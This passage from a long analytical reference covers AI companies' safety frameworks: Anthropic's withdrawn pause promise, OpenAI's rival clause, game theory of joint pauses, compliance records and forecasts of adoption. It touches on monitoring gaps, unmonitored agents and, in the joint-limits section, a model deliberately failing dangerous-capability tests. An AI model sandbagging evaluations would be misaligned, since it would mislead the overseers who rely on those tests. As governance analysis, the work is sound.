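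The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company needs to protect its secrets, and OpenAI may be unable to give details for legal reasons. But employees who work with outside evaluators now know that colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute over such contacts, and they may not know what is allowed. Some will probably share less, whatever OpenAI intended.

In a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, the three urged the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors. They also asked it to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to set clear rules for staff who work with outside safety groups. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

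Employees are often the only people who can compare a private plan with what a company does. Anthropic lets its staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The recipients must include at least one executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a board member if the complaint is about that officer. The board receives an update every quarter. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but it only "may" tell the public.

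California protects staff who report violations to the Attorney General, but this would not clearly cover an employee who took a concern to METR, which is a nonprofit. Staff who resign can warn the public, but they may not be able to reveal the documents behind their concerns. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at about the time of the dismissals. Thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* reports that he said AI companies were not nearly careful enough and urged people to look beyond rules to the companies' culture. A general warning like this may be right, but outsiders can't use it to check whether a company broke a particular promise.

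### Do the arguments for privacy hold up?

The main argument for publishing a plan is that outsiders can check whether the company follows it. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards because the requirement was public. But outsiders can learn little from a plan about what staff do in practice. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Outsiders would have struggled to discover either lapse from the policy alone, so they also need access to records.

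Publication also lets governments and competitors use a plan. Williams and Freund note that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is much better and costs no more to adopt, but it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell when commitments like this apply. Competitors are therefore less likely to copy safeguards that a company keeps secret.

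Employees can cite a public promise without revealing anything confidential. The three researchers did this when they reminded OpenAI of its commitment to outside auditors. If that commitment had existed only in an internal document, mentioning it might have led to another accusation of mishandling information.

Security is the strongest reason to keep some details private. A detailed account of how a company guards its weights or filters dangerous questions would help people who want to get past those protections. Publishing the test questions could also make the tests less reliable, because the questions might end up in a later model's training data.

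The argument about trade secrets is harder to assess. Anthropic has a legitimate commercial interest in withholding research methods that would help its competitors, and withholding them may also improve safety if it keeps other developers from speeding up. But as AI accelerates research, these secrets become more valuable and the public has a greater need to know how fast progress is. METR's assessment shows that an outside reviewer can report the conclusion while the company keeps the evidence private, though readers then have to trust the reviewer.

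Another worry is that companies will be less candid if they have to publish. The examples Anthropic withheld from the August report made its monitoring look worse, but the public version still contained a lot of bad news. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the document, the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter, then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other disclosures, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. So a company can be fairly candid in public if it wants to be, but Anthropic may not be typical.

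Public promises tend to become vaguer, as some of xAI's and Google DeepMind's have, and California's penalties give companies another reason to avoid firm ones. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic's old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because this could require very expensive safeguards or even a pause. They think it is better for a company to admit its limits than to leave in place promises it won't follow. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi is more critical of the new policy, arguing that it depends mainly on trust because it is so flexible and Anthropic can change it at any time.

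A private plan can be just as vague as a public one, and outsiders would have no way to find out.

Companies could publish the parts that are of little use to attackers or competitors, such as the decision-makers' job titles, the deadlines, what happens by default if safeguards are late, and the conditions for resuming work. They could show the security details to an outside reviewer. They could also give the reviewer their test cut-offs before testing begins and publish them with the results, so readers would know that the cut-offs had not been changed after the company saw the results.

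## Can a company abandon its plan when competitors press ahead?

A company can rewrite its voluntary plan even after publishing it, and competition gives it a reason to. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training or delay releases when its safeguards were not ready. It argued that a company that stopped alone could leave the world less safe. OpenAI's plan allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival is less careful. Both companies are responding to a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all companies held back, but each has a reason not to.

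### Two companies and a pause

Suppose companies A and B each have a model that needs more safety work, and each must decide whether to pause training. The invented scores below combine each company's profit with its own view of the danger, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

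If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B, so both continue and get 1 each. They would have got 3 each if both had paused.

A promise to pause doesn't help if either company could secretly break it. But suppose the scores are monthly and each company can check what the other is doing. A can then offer to pause for as long as B does. If B cheats from the start of a year-long pause and A takes *d* months to notice, B gets 4 points a month until then and 1 point a month afterwards:

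4d + (12 − d) = 12 + 3d

B would get 36 points by keeping its word, so it would gain by cheating only if A took more than eight months to notice. If A noticed after one month, B would get 15 points.

A fixed end date weakens this arrangement, because company B could cheat in the last month and company A would find out too late to respond. Pausing until both companies have met a safety condition is safer, because neither then knows in advance which month will be the last.

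Verification helps even more if both companies are seriously worried about the danger. Suppose pausing together is worth 5 to each, more than the 4 from racing ahead alone. Then neither wants to cheat, but each still loses by pausing alone. With these numbers, A should pause if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to pause, and being able to check could give it that confidence.

A company that is behind might prefer a race to a joint pause. Checking would do little to stop such a company, which would need another reason to pause, such as a law. In the original table, a 2-point penalty for continuing would be enough to make pausing the better choice for each company, whatever the other did.

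### What Anthropic promised and what it withdrew

Anthropic promised in its first policy, from September 2023, to pause training or delay releases whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for them. It expected the requirements for the next level to be "difficult, binding constraints", and it expected most later changes to the policy to be incremental. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and that the promise to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable aspect.

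Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception for the conduct of others. The company might loosen its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments.

The second version, from October 2024, made the exception much broader by letting an ordinary competitor trigger it. In 2023, Anthropic had refused to treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. Now it might lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading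 the US government to act.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, still had the promise to pause in its main text. If the stricter safeguards were late, Anthropic would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it found none, it would replace a released model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic thought it would rarely need the harshest steps.

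Version 3.0 removed the general promise on 24 February 2026. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic had previously started from a high standard that it could lower if competitors were careless. It now starts from a lower standard and promises to go higher only if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The first was that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but did not show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results weakened that case.

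Anthropic's second reason was that US politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Its third was that one company alone might be unable to meet the requirements for more advanced models. It cited RAND's judgement that the highest of RAND's five security levels is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its future requirements to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

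These are good reasons to stop promising particular safeguards, but they do not by themselves justify dropping the pause, which was meant for cases where those safeguards were out of reach. Anthropic justifies dropping it by pointing to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped while others went on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

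#### The promises that depend on competitors

In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic made three narrower promises:

- **If Anthropic is clearly in the lead.** If it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
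- **If all close competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall standard. It will delay development and release until it does.
- **If a competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic will try to match it if the cost is no greater, but will not necessarily delay anything.

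"Highly capable" refers to Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The first two promises therefore don't require delaying a model that is dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

The two promises to delay also do not cover the case that worries people most, in which a careless competitor is close behind Anthropic. One promise applies only if Anthropic has a clear lead, and the other only if its competitors are all careful. This gap follows from Anthropic's reasoning, but it means that a single reckless company can release Anthropic from both promises.

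The second promise resembles one company's offer, in the two-company example, to pause for as long as the other does. If every leading company made this promise, either careful or careless conduct could sustain itself. The companies would also need a way to show one another strong evidence of safety.

On 2 April 2026, five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic added the statement that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases. It described the addition as mostly a clarification, and it alone still decides whether to pause.

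### Did Anthropic break its word?

Critics argue that people had relied on the promise. When a commenter complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", according to thezvi. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company.

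Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, said that Anthropic and its staff had used the promise to dismiss critics and recruit people who cared about safety. He said they had also used it to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider tougher regulation.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He wrote that the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part. But he saw the voluntary commitments as a way to bring about regulation by showing that such rules could work. Hubinger maintained that he had only said where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

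Thomas also disclosed that many staff could see discussions of something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Companies often consider changes they never make, but outsiders relied for more than a year on wording that people inside the company were openly reconsidering.

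Critics also complain that Anthropic weakened its promises as they came to matter. In 2023 the company promised to define the tests for AI Safety Level 4 before it trained a model that needed Level 3. It dropped that promise on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it first activated the Level 3 safeguards, because it thought fixed levels added unnecessary complexity. In May it narrowed its security standard just before that standard applied. It dropped the promise to pause two weeks after reporting that it was finding it harder to rule out automated research. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, but together the changes show that a promise gives little protection if the company can reconsider it just as keeping it is about to become difficult.

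Chris Painter of METR feared that without the old thresholds, at which a model's abilities could trigger a halt, there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single moment causes alarm. Williams and Freund add that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A risk report that describes a high risk and then justifies the release is unlikely to have the same effect.

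#### The case for changing it

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company felt that stopping its training of models "wouldn't actually help anyone", and denied that the new policy was a U-turn. Williams and Freund support the change on balance. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They had already thought a pause unlikely, and point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it was already using.

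Some of the harshest critics agree the old promise was unworkable. Habryka thought Anthropic was right to abandon it but should be held accountable for having made it, and thezvi thanked the company for announcing the change before it broke the promise in practice. Neither wanted Anthropic to pause just because it had once said it would. They mainly disagree with the company about how much anyone should trust its next promise. thezvi suggests the company say what it "intends" to do instead of calling its plans commitments.

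Revising a plan openly is clearly better than breaking it quietly. It is less clear that a pause by one company would raise the total risk. If a company continues alongside a careless competitor, two companies are creating risks instead of one. Continuing lowers the total risk only if the company makes its competitor's work safer, or influences the rest of the industry, by enough to outweigh the danger it adds. Anthropic explains how this could happen, but its policy contains no estimate of the size of either effect. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 was too short to show whether a company that stops loses its influence.

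Williams and Freund also argue that if Anthropic thinks the problem is one of collective action, it should do more to push for regulation that binds everyone. Anthropic has since publicly called for a global pause in AI development, which partly addresses this criticism.

They also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Six weeks later, Meta softened its wording on stopping development, which fits the worry but doesn't show that Anthropic's decision was the cause.

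### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind say about rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's plan has included a clause that lets it lower the safeguards it requires in an area if another company develops or releases a model with High or Critical ability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes a shorter summary that mentions only a rival's release of such a model, but the clause also covers models that a rival has developed and not released.

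| Plan | What a rival has to do | What the company may then do | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Bring the world close to catastrophe through reckless development | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and explain itself in public as far as possible |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or be about to | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
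| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Nothing, unless Anthropic uses rivals' risks to justify its own | Continue without meeting its recommended industry standard | Explain the decision in a risk report; the board and trust must approve it if rivals' risks play a major role |
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Develop or release a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Lower its required safeguards in that area | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in risk and stay more protective than the rival |

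OpenAI's conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote, especially the promise to remain more protective than the rival. But if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could weaken its own considerably and still be more protective. The limit on overall risk may not prevent this, because a second dangerous model seems to add little danger when anyone can already misuse the first. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI announced it.

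Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. A competitor's carelessness could therefore influence a release without OpenAI formally using the clause that lets it lower its requirements, in which case the public announcement and the clause's other conditions would not apply.

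This is one reason to be cautious about how firmly the framework binds the company. Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions the framework demands, encourages, allows or discourages, and reached the conclusion stated in their paper's title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. The clause remains part of OpenAI's approach, at least until the company publishes its promised rewrite.

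Google DeepMind is less specific than OpenAI about what it would do. It says its recommended security measures would bring their full benefit only if the whole industry adopted them. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it also warned that its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI has to announce that it is lowering a requirement, but Google DeepMind's general warning gives outsiders no specific event to watch for.

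Anthropic's current policy requires more explanation than its old footnote did. If the company considers the industry's overall risk high and uses the risks its rivals pose to justify going ahead, its risk report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and the steps Anthropic took to warn the public and encourage regulation. This could make the decision easier to criticise, though Anthropic would still be free to go ahead.

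### Have companies kept their voluntary promises?

Companies have applied some costly safeguards, but they have often produced documents late, and several have changed promises before they had to keep them.

| Promise or stated plan | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Seoul signatories would publish a framework by February 2025 | 12 of 20 had done so by December 2025 |
| xAI would replace its draft framework within three months | It took about six |
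| xAI would share the results of its tests | It released Grok 4 without a model card |
| Google would publish safety information about its new models | The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came about three weeks after the model first became available |
| Anthropic would test its models on schedule | It finished one round three days late |
| Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards if it could not show that a model was safely below a threshold | It did so for Claude Opus 4 |
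| Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready | It withdrew the promise without ever having used it |
| OpenAI expected to update its framework before it had a Critical model | It declared Astra Critical without having published an update |

Some of these failures matter much more than others. A test that finishes three days late probably changes nothing, but without a model card, outsiders cannot judge a model that people are already using.

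The most systematic evidence concerns an earlier set of promises. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments (*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

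A zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected, because the researchers could score only what was public. A company might have excellent security without disclosing it. But a government that accepts such a promise, or a competitor deciding whether to hold back, can't tell that company from one that has done nothing.

Some promises were never written down clearly enough to judge whether they were kept. Several people recall Anthropic employees telling them in the company's early years that it would not advance the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later built some of the most capable models in the world. Thezvi accepts that Anthropic may never have made a formal promise, but argues that it must have known what people believed and did nothing to correct them.

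Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards in 2025 and credits its policy with making it develop them, though it also says it could do this at a reasonable cost. This is a counterexample to the claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, that whenever one promises to do something safe and expensive later, it backs out when the time comes. But no company is yet known to have carried out a long and expensive halt because its plan required one, so the promises that would matter most in a race remain untested.

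### Could the companies agree on joint limits?

Companies unwilling to stop alone could agree to stop at the same point. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits on how far their models may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

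This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry. It addresses the main weakness of Anthropic's old promise, because a company that stopped at a limit would know that its competitors were supposed to stop there too. But it works only if every company can tell when another has reached the limit.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the probabilities vary, the calculation uses a kind of average, so probabilities of one in two for one word and one in eight for another also give 4 (the square root of 2 × 8). Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that companies already track during training,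 and it often improves before anyone has tested what the model can do.

Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit based on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it correspondingly better at predicting text.

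Kaplan's objection is serious because a joint limit depends on detecting cheating. In the two-company example, B was better off keeping its word only if A would notice a breach soon enough. If B can make its model much more dangerous while barely changing the model's perplexity, A may not notice. The companies would also have to use the same test text and count words in the same way, or their perplexity figures would not be comparable.

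A limit on computing power would be easier for outsiders to check, but Kaplan says that better methods have contributed more than computing power to recent progress. Direct tests of dangerous abilities come closest to measuring what the limit is meant to prevent, but Anthropic found them ambiguous, and a model may be able to fail them on purpose. An agreement would probably need several measures, with inspectors who could look at training records as well as test scores.

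Companies might not be the right people to run a system for judging whether AI models are safe. Anthropic's policy already recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. Until governments set up such a system, the policy suggests that auditors and standards bodies could review the arguments on a voluntary basis. It also recommends that countries harmonise their rules, because an agreement among American companies would not restrain a developer elsewhere that preferred to catch up.

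## How many companies had such plans by 2025, and how many will by 2030 and 2035?

By the end of 2025, the three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all had public plans, as did slightly more than half of frontier developers overall. The finding for the three companies is solid, but the overall share could easily change with a different list of companies or a stricter definition of a plan.

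### What counts as having a plan?

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports an April and May 2023 survey of 51 experts about 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level across a wide range of cognitive tasks). The experts broadly agreed that these companies should have an emergency response plan, practise using it, and pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. One suggestion from respondents was that companies should write down what they would do with a system with such abilities.

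Mathers, Leech and colleagues turned this suggestion into two forecasting questions in *Long list of AI questions* (2023). They asked what proportion of leading companies in 2025, 2030 and 2035 would have a written plan for what to do if they thought they were about to train a very powerful system, such as human-level AI or AI that might recursively improve itself. They also asked what proportion would have such a plan that the public can read. They rated the question about written plans as more important, but warned that it might be impossible to settle, presumably because companies can keep their plans private.

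The answer also depends on which companies count as leading. Mathers and colleagues include any company that, in the last two years, has carried out a training run using at least 1% as much compute as the largest so far. If the largest run had used 10^27 operations, a company would qualify with a run of 10^25, so the definition could include companies well behind the best.

The grid below uses three groups instead: the three leading companies, the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, and 22 frontier developers (the 20 companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, plus DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud). A plan "names actions" if it sets a capability threshold and describes what the company will or may do when a model reaches it. A weaker plan might promise only to assess the risk.

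| At the end of 2025 | Any written plan, public or private | A written plan that names actions | Any public plan | A public plan that names actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one leading company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All three leading companies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All nine graded companies | Unknown | Unknown | No (5 of 9) | No (5 of 9) |
| Most of the 22 frontier developers | Yes (at least 12) | Unknown (at least 9) | Yes (12 of 22) | No (9 of 22) |

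The counts of 12 and 9 come from METR. All 12 public plans describe safeguards, but three set no threshold at which the company would act.

Most of the developers (12 of 22) have plans, but that majority depends on a single plan. Cohere's framework has no thresholds and no conditions for halting, and excluding it would lower the total to 11 of 22, or half. Adding two developers without plans to the list would also lower the share to half. Counting the partial documents from IBM and Samsung would raise the total to 14 of 22.

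Stricter definitions give lower numbers. Only seven plans would count if they needed conditions for halting development as well as thresholds. The original question is also narrower, since it concerns human-level or self-improving AI, not weapons or cyberattacks. G42's thresholds covered only biological threats and cyberattacks, and Meta did not add loss of control until 2026, so at most seven public plans fit that question. The three leading companies' plans all fit, because each had a threshold for AI that automates AI research.

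Mathers and colleagues also asked about a company that is "about to train" such a system, but most plans respond to tests of a model that already exists. Anthropic's 2025 policy came closest to the original wording. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, an overview of several companies' plans, Anthropic had to have the safeguards for each threshold in place before it trained a model that crossed that threshold.

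### What did forecasters predict?

Nobody appears to have published a forecast of how many companies would have such plans in 2025, 2030 or 2035. Mathers and colleagues posed these questions without answering them. The nearest forecasts are on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, and they mostly concern actions that would require much more from a company than writing a document.

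*Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models* (jleibowich and will_aldred, 2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would pause a model before 2025 because they had detected dangerous abilities. The question attracted 52 forecasters and resolved as "no" for all three companies in January 2025.

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) collected forecasts on whether one of these companies would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training runs above a certain size for safety reasons. The forecast probability was 4% in January 2025, 2.5% by the middle of the year, and 0.1% in October. No company is known to have announced such a pause before the deadline.

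The forecasters were right about 2025, but OpenAI paused some of its training less than eight months after the deadline. Mathers and colleagues had suggested a similar question about OpenAI and DeepMind with a deadline at the end of 2026. OpenAI's pause came before that deadline, but it might not qualify because the company did not announce a halt to every run above a stated size.

Forecasters also thought it unlikely that several companies would jointly commit to constraining their AI's capabilities before 2026. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* put the chance at 17%, and later at 10%. Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026* records the answer as no.

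Two other questions help in judging whether every developer will have a plan. The forecast on Metaculus' *Will there be a leading AI lab with no internal safety team* was 50% that at least one leading company would have no such team in 2026, and the answer turned out to be yes. A company without a safety team would struggle to carry out a serious response plan. A user called sandman (2025) asked, in *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*, whether any company would release a frontier model in 2029 without outside tests for dangerous capabilities. The forecast rose from 60% in October 2025 to 75% in June 2026, according to Metaculus' *Will every frontier AI lab collaborate with at least one other frontier*.

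| Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One of the three leading companies announces a pause in all large training runs before 2026 | 4% (81 forecasters, January 2025) | 0.1% (129, October 2025) | No such announcement known |
| Three or more frontier developers jointly commit to constrain their AI before 2026 | 17% (53 forecasters) | 10% (mid-2025) | No |
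| A leading company has no safety team in 2026 | 50% | | Yes |
| A leading company has no safety team in 2030 | 37% | 28% (41, June 2026) | Open |
| A leading company has no safety team in 2036 | 16% | 20% (41, June 2026) | Open |
| A company releases a frontier model in 2029 without outside tests | 60% (49, October 2025) | 75% (63, June 2026) | Open |
| A US federal rule requires safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029 | 25% (114, October 2025) | 34% (167, June 2026) | Open |

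Some of these questions drew forecasts from only a few dozen people, so a change of several percentage points may not mean much. A single careless company would be enough for a "yes" on outside tests in 2029, so the 75% forecast is compatible with most companies testing their models properly.

### What will affect adoption by 2030?

#### Legal duties and federal override

Laws in California, New York and Illinois require companies to publish their plans, so the leading American companies will probably still have public plans in 2030, even if those plans become vaguer.

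Congress or the courts could remove these duties. A Justice Department task force for challenging state AI laws began work in January 2026, according to State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America*. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that under one proposed federal framework, Congress might override state laws before it works out the federal rules, which could leave a period when neither applies. The institute also notes that the proposal doesn't define "severe risk," a term it uses.

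Forecasters do not expect quick federal action. In July 2026, Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* put the chance of either one that year at 21%, based on 820 forecasters. *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, a question by will_aldred and Lawrence, stood much higher, at 83% for 2030. But that figure comes from only 44 people and dates from October 2024, before the change of administration in Washington.

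If the state laws were overridden, companies would not necessarily withdraw their plans. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published theirs before any law required it, and companies that signed the European Union's code would still have to give the AI Office a framework. Some companies might stop publishing their plans, though, which is more likely than their dropping the plans altogether.

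#### The growth in published plans

The number of published plans rose from two at the end of 2023 to five a year later, then jumped to twelve around the Seoul deadline and stayed there for the rest of 2025. The early trend is therefore a poor basis for forecasting 2030. Companies will probably publish new plans mainly when a law starts to apply to them or governments agree on another deadline.

#### New companies and open-weight developers

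If three new developers joined the list of 22 without publishing plans, the share with published plans would fall from 55% (12 of 22) to 48% (12 of 25). If two of the existing developers also published plans, the share would be 56% (14 of 25). The share could also rise because weaker companies leave the frontier. If four of the ten developers without plans dropped off the original list, it would reach 67% (12 of 18).

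In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave about even odds that two or more new leading companies would emerge by 2030. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has a central estimate of October 2031 for when the start-up Reflection AI will have one of the world's five best models, and October 2036 for another start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. Both estimates have ranges from the late 2020s to never.

DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have all released models whose weights anyone can download, and none had a public framework in mid-2026. If one of them became one of the world's three leading developers, it could no longer be true that all three have public frameworks, even if no company had withdrawn one. An open-weight developer can still promise to test a model and hold it back, but not to restrict it after release.

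#### Weaker promises

Companies can keep publishing plans while promising less in them, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its general promise to pause. At a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held with their 2023 survey, participants said the obstacles to better practices included competition between companies and liability, since someone suing a company could use its own records of the risks as evidence. California's suit against OpenAI makes the worry about liability more concrete.

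### Estimates for 2030 and 2035

The percentages in this table are this reference's own estimates, not published forecasts. "Leading companies" means the three with the most capable models at the time, which may not be today's three. The estimates for frontier developers assume that the list of 22 is updated, using the same method, as companies join or leave the frontier.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2030 | End of 2035 |
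| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one leading company has a public plan that names actions | Yes | 95–99% | 70–95% |
| All three leading companies have a written plan, public or private | Yes | 90–98% | 65–95% |
| All three leading companies have a public plan that names actions | Yes | 65–85% | 35–80% |
| Most frontier developers have a public plan of any kind | Yes, narrowly | 60–80% | 35–80% |
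| Most frontier developers have a public plan that names actions | No | 40–65% | 25–75% |
| Every frontier developer has a public plan that names actions | No | 3–10% | 3–25% |
| All three leading companies promise to halt development if safeguards are not ready, with no exception for competitors | No | 5–20% | 5–40% |

A rough calculation shows where the 2030 estimate for all three leading companies comes from. Suppose there is an 80% chance that at least one law still requires American companies to publish plans. If it does, the chance that the three leading companies all have public plans that name actions might be 90%. Without the law it might be 65%:

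0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.65 = 0.85

This assumes that all three are American companies or otherwise covered by the law. Suppose there is a 15% chance that at least one is not, and only a 40% chance in that case that all three have such plans:

0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.40 ≈ 0.78

The result is about 78%. If the publication laws were certain to disappear, it would fall to about 61%. If they were certain to survive, it would rise only to about 83%, since companies have other reasons to publish and the laws don't guarantee a specific plan. Doubling the chance that a company outside these laws joins the top three would lower the 78% estimate to about 72%. All the inputs are judgements, so the table gives a range.

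The estimated chance that every frontier developer will publish a plan is low because a single exception would make it false. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that every frontier developer would be working with at least one other on safety research at the start of 2030. Publishing a plan is easier than collaborating on research, but small developers and those in countries without a publication law have little reason to publish one.

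Companies could still make stronger promises to halt if they agreed on the joint limits that OpenAI's leaders proposed, but the recent trend has been towards weaker promises.

### Why is 2035 so much less certain?

AI may change more between 2030 and 2035 than these plans can anticipate. In June 2026, the central estimate on Metaculus for the first "weakly general" AI system was May 2028. For a general AI system, which has to meet a higher standard, it was February 2033, with a range from 2029 to 2041. If AI develops that quickly, it could outperform top human experts well before 2035.

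In that case, the original question may no longer make sense, because a company cannot be about to build its first human-level system if it built one years earlier. Its plan would have to cover later dangers, such as the next stage of self-improvement, and AI systems might do much of the testing and decision-making. That would make it less clear what it means for a company to have a plan, or whether people could still carry it out.

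Governments may also take over decisions that companies now make. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes a proposal by Dario Amodei under which the US and China would require testing before release and limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance that both countries would be party to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development at 16% for 2030 and 25% for 2035. Only 22 people had taken part. Under such a treaty, inspectors might set the thresholds and keep the details secret. Companies would then be less likely to have public plans of their own, even though outsiders would be checking the companies more strictly.

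A serious accident could raise or lower the numbers. It might lead governments to require detailed plans from every developer, or to put the most advanced work under state control, where the plans could be classified. A long period without accidents could weaken the rules if politicians came to see them as unnecessary.

Several nearer events should change the estimates before then:

- **A federal law that overrides the states.** If it contained no duty to publish, the 2030 estimate for most frontier developers having a public plan should fall by perhaps 15 percentage points. If it required every large developer to publish one, the estimate should rise by about as much.
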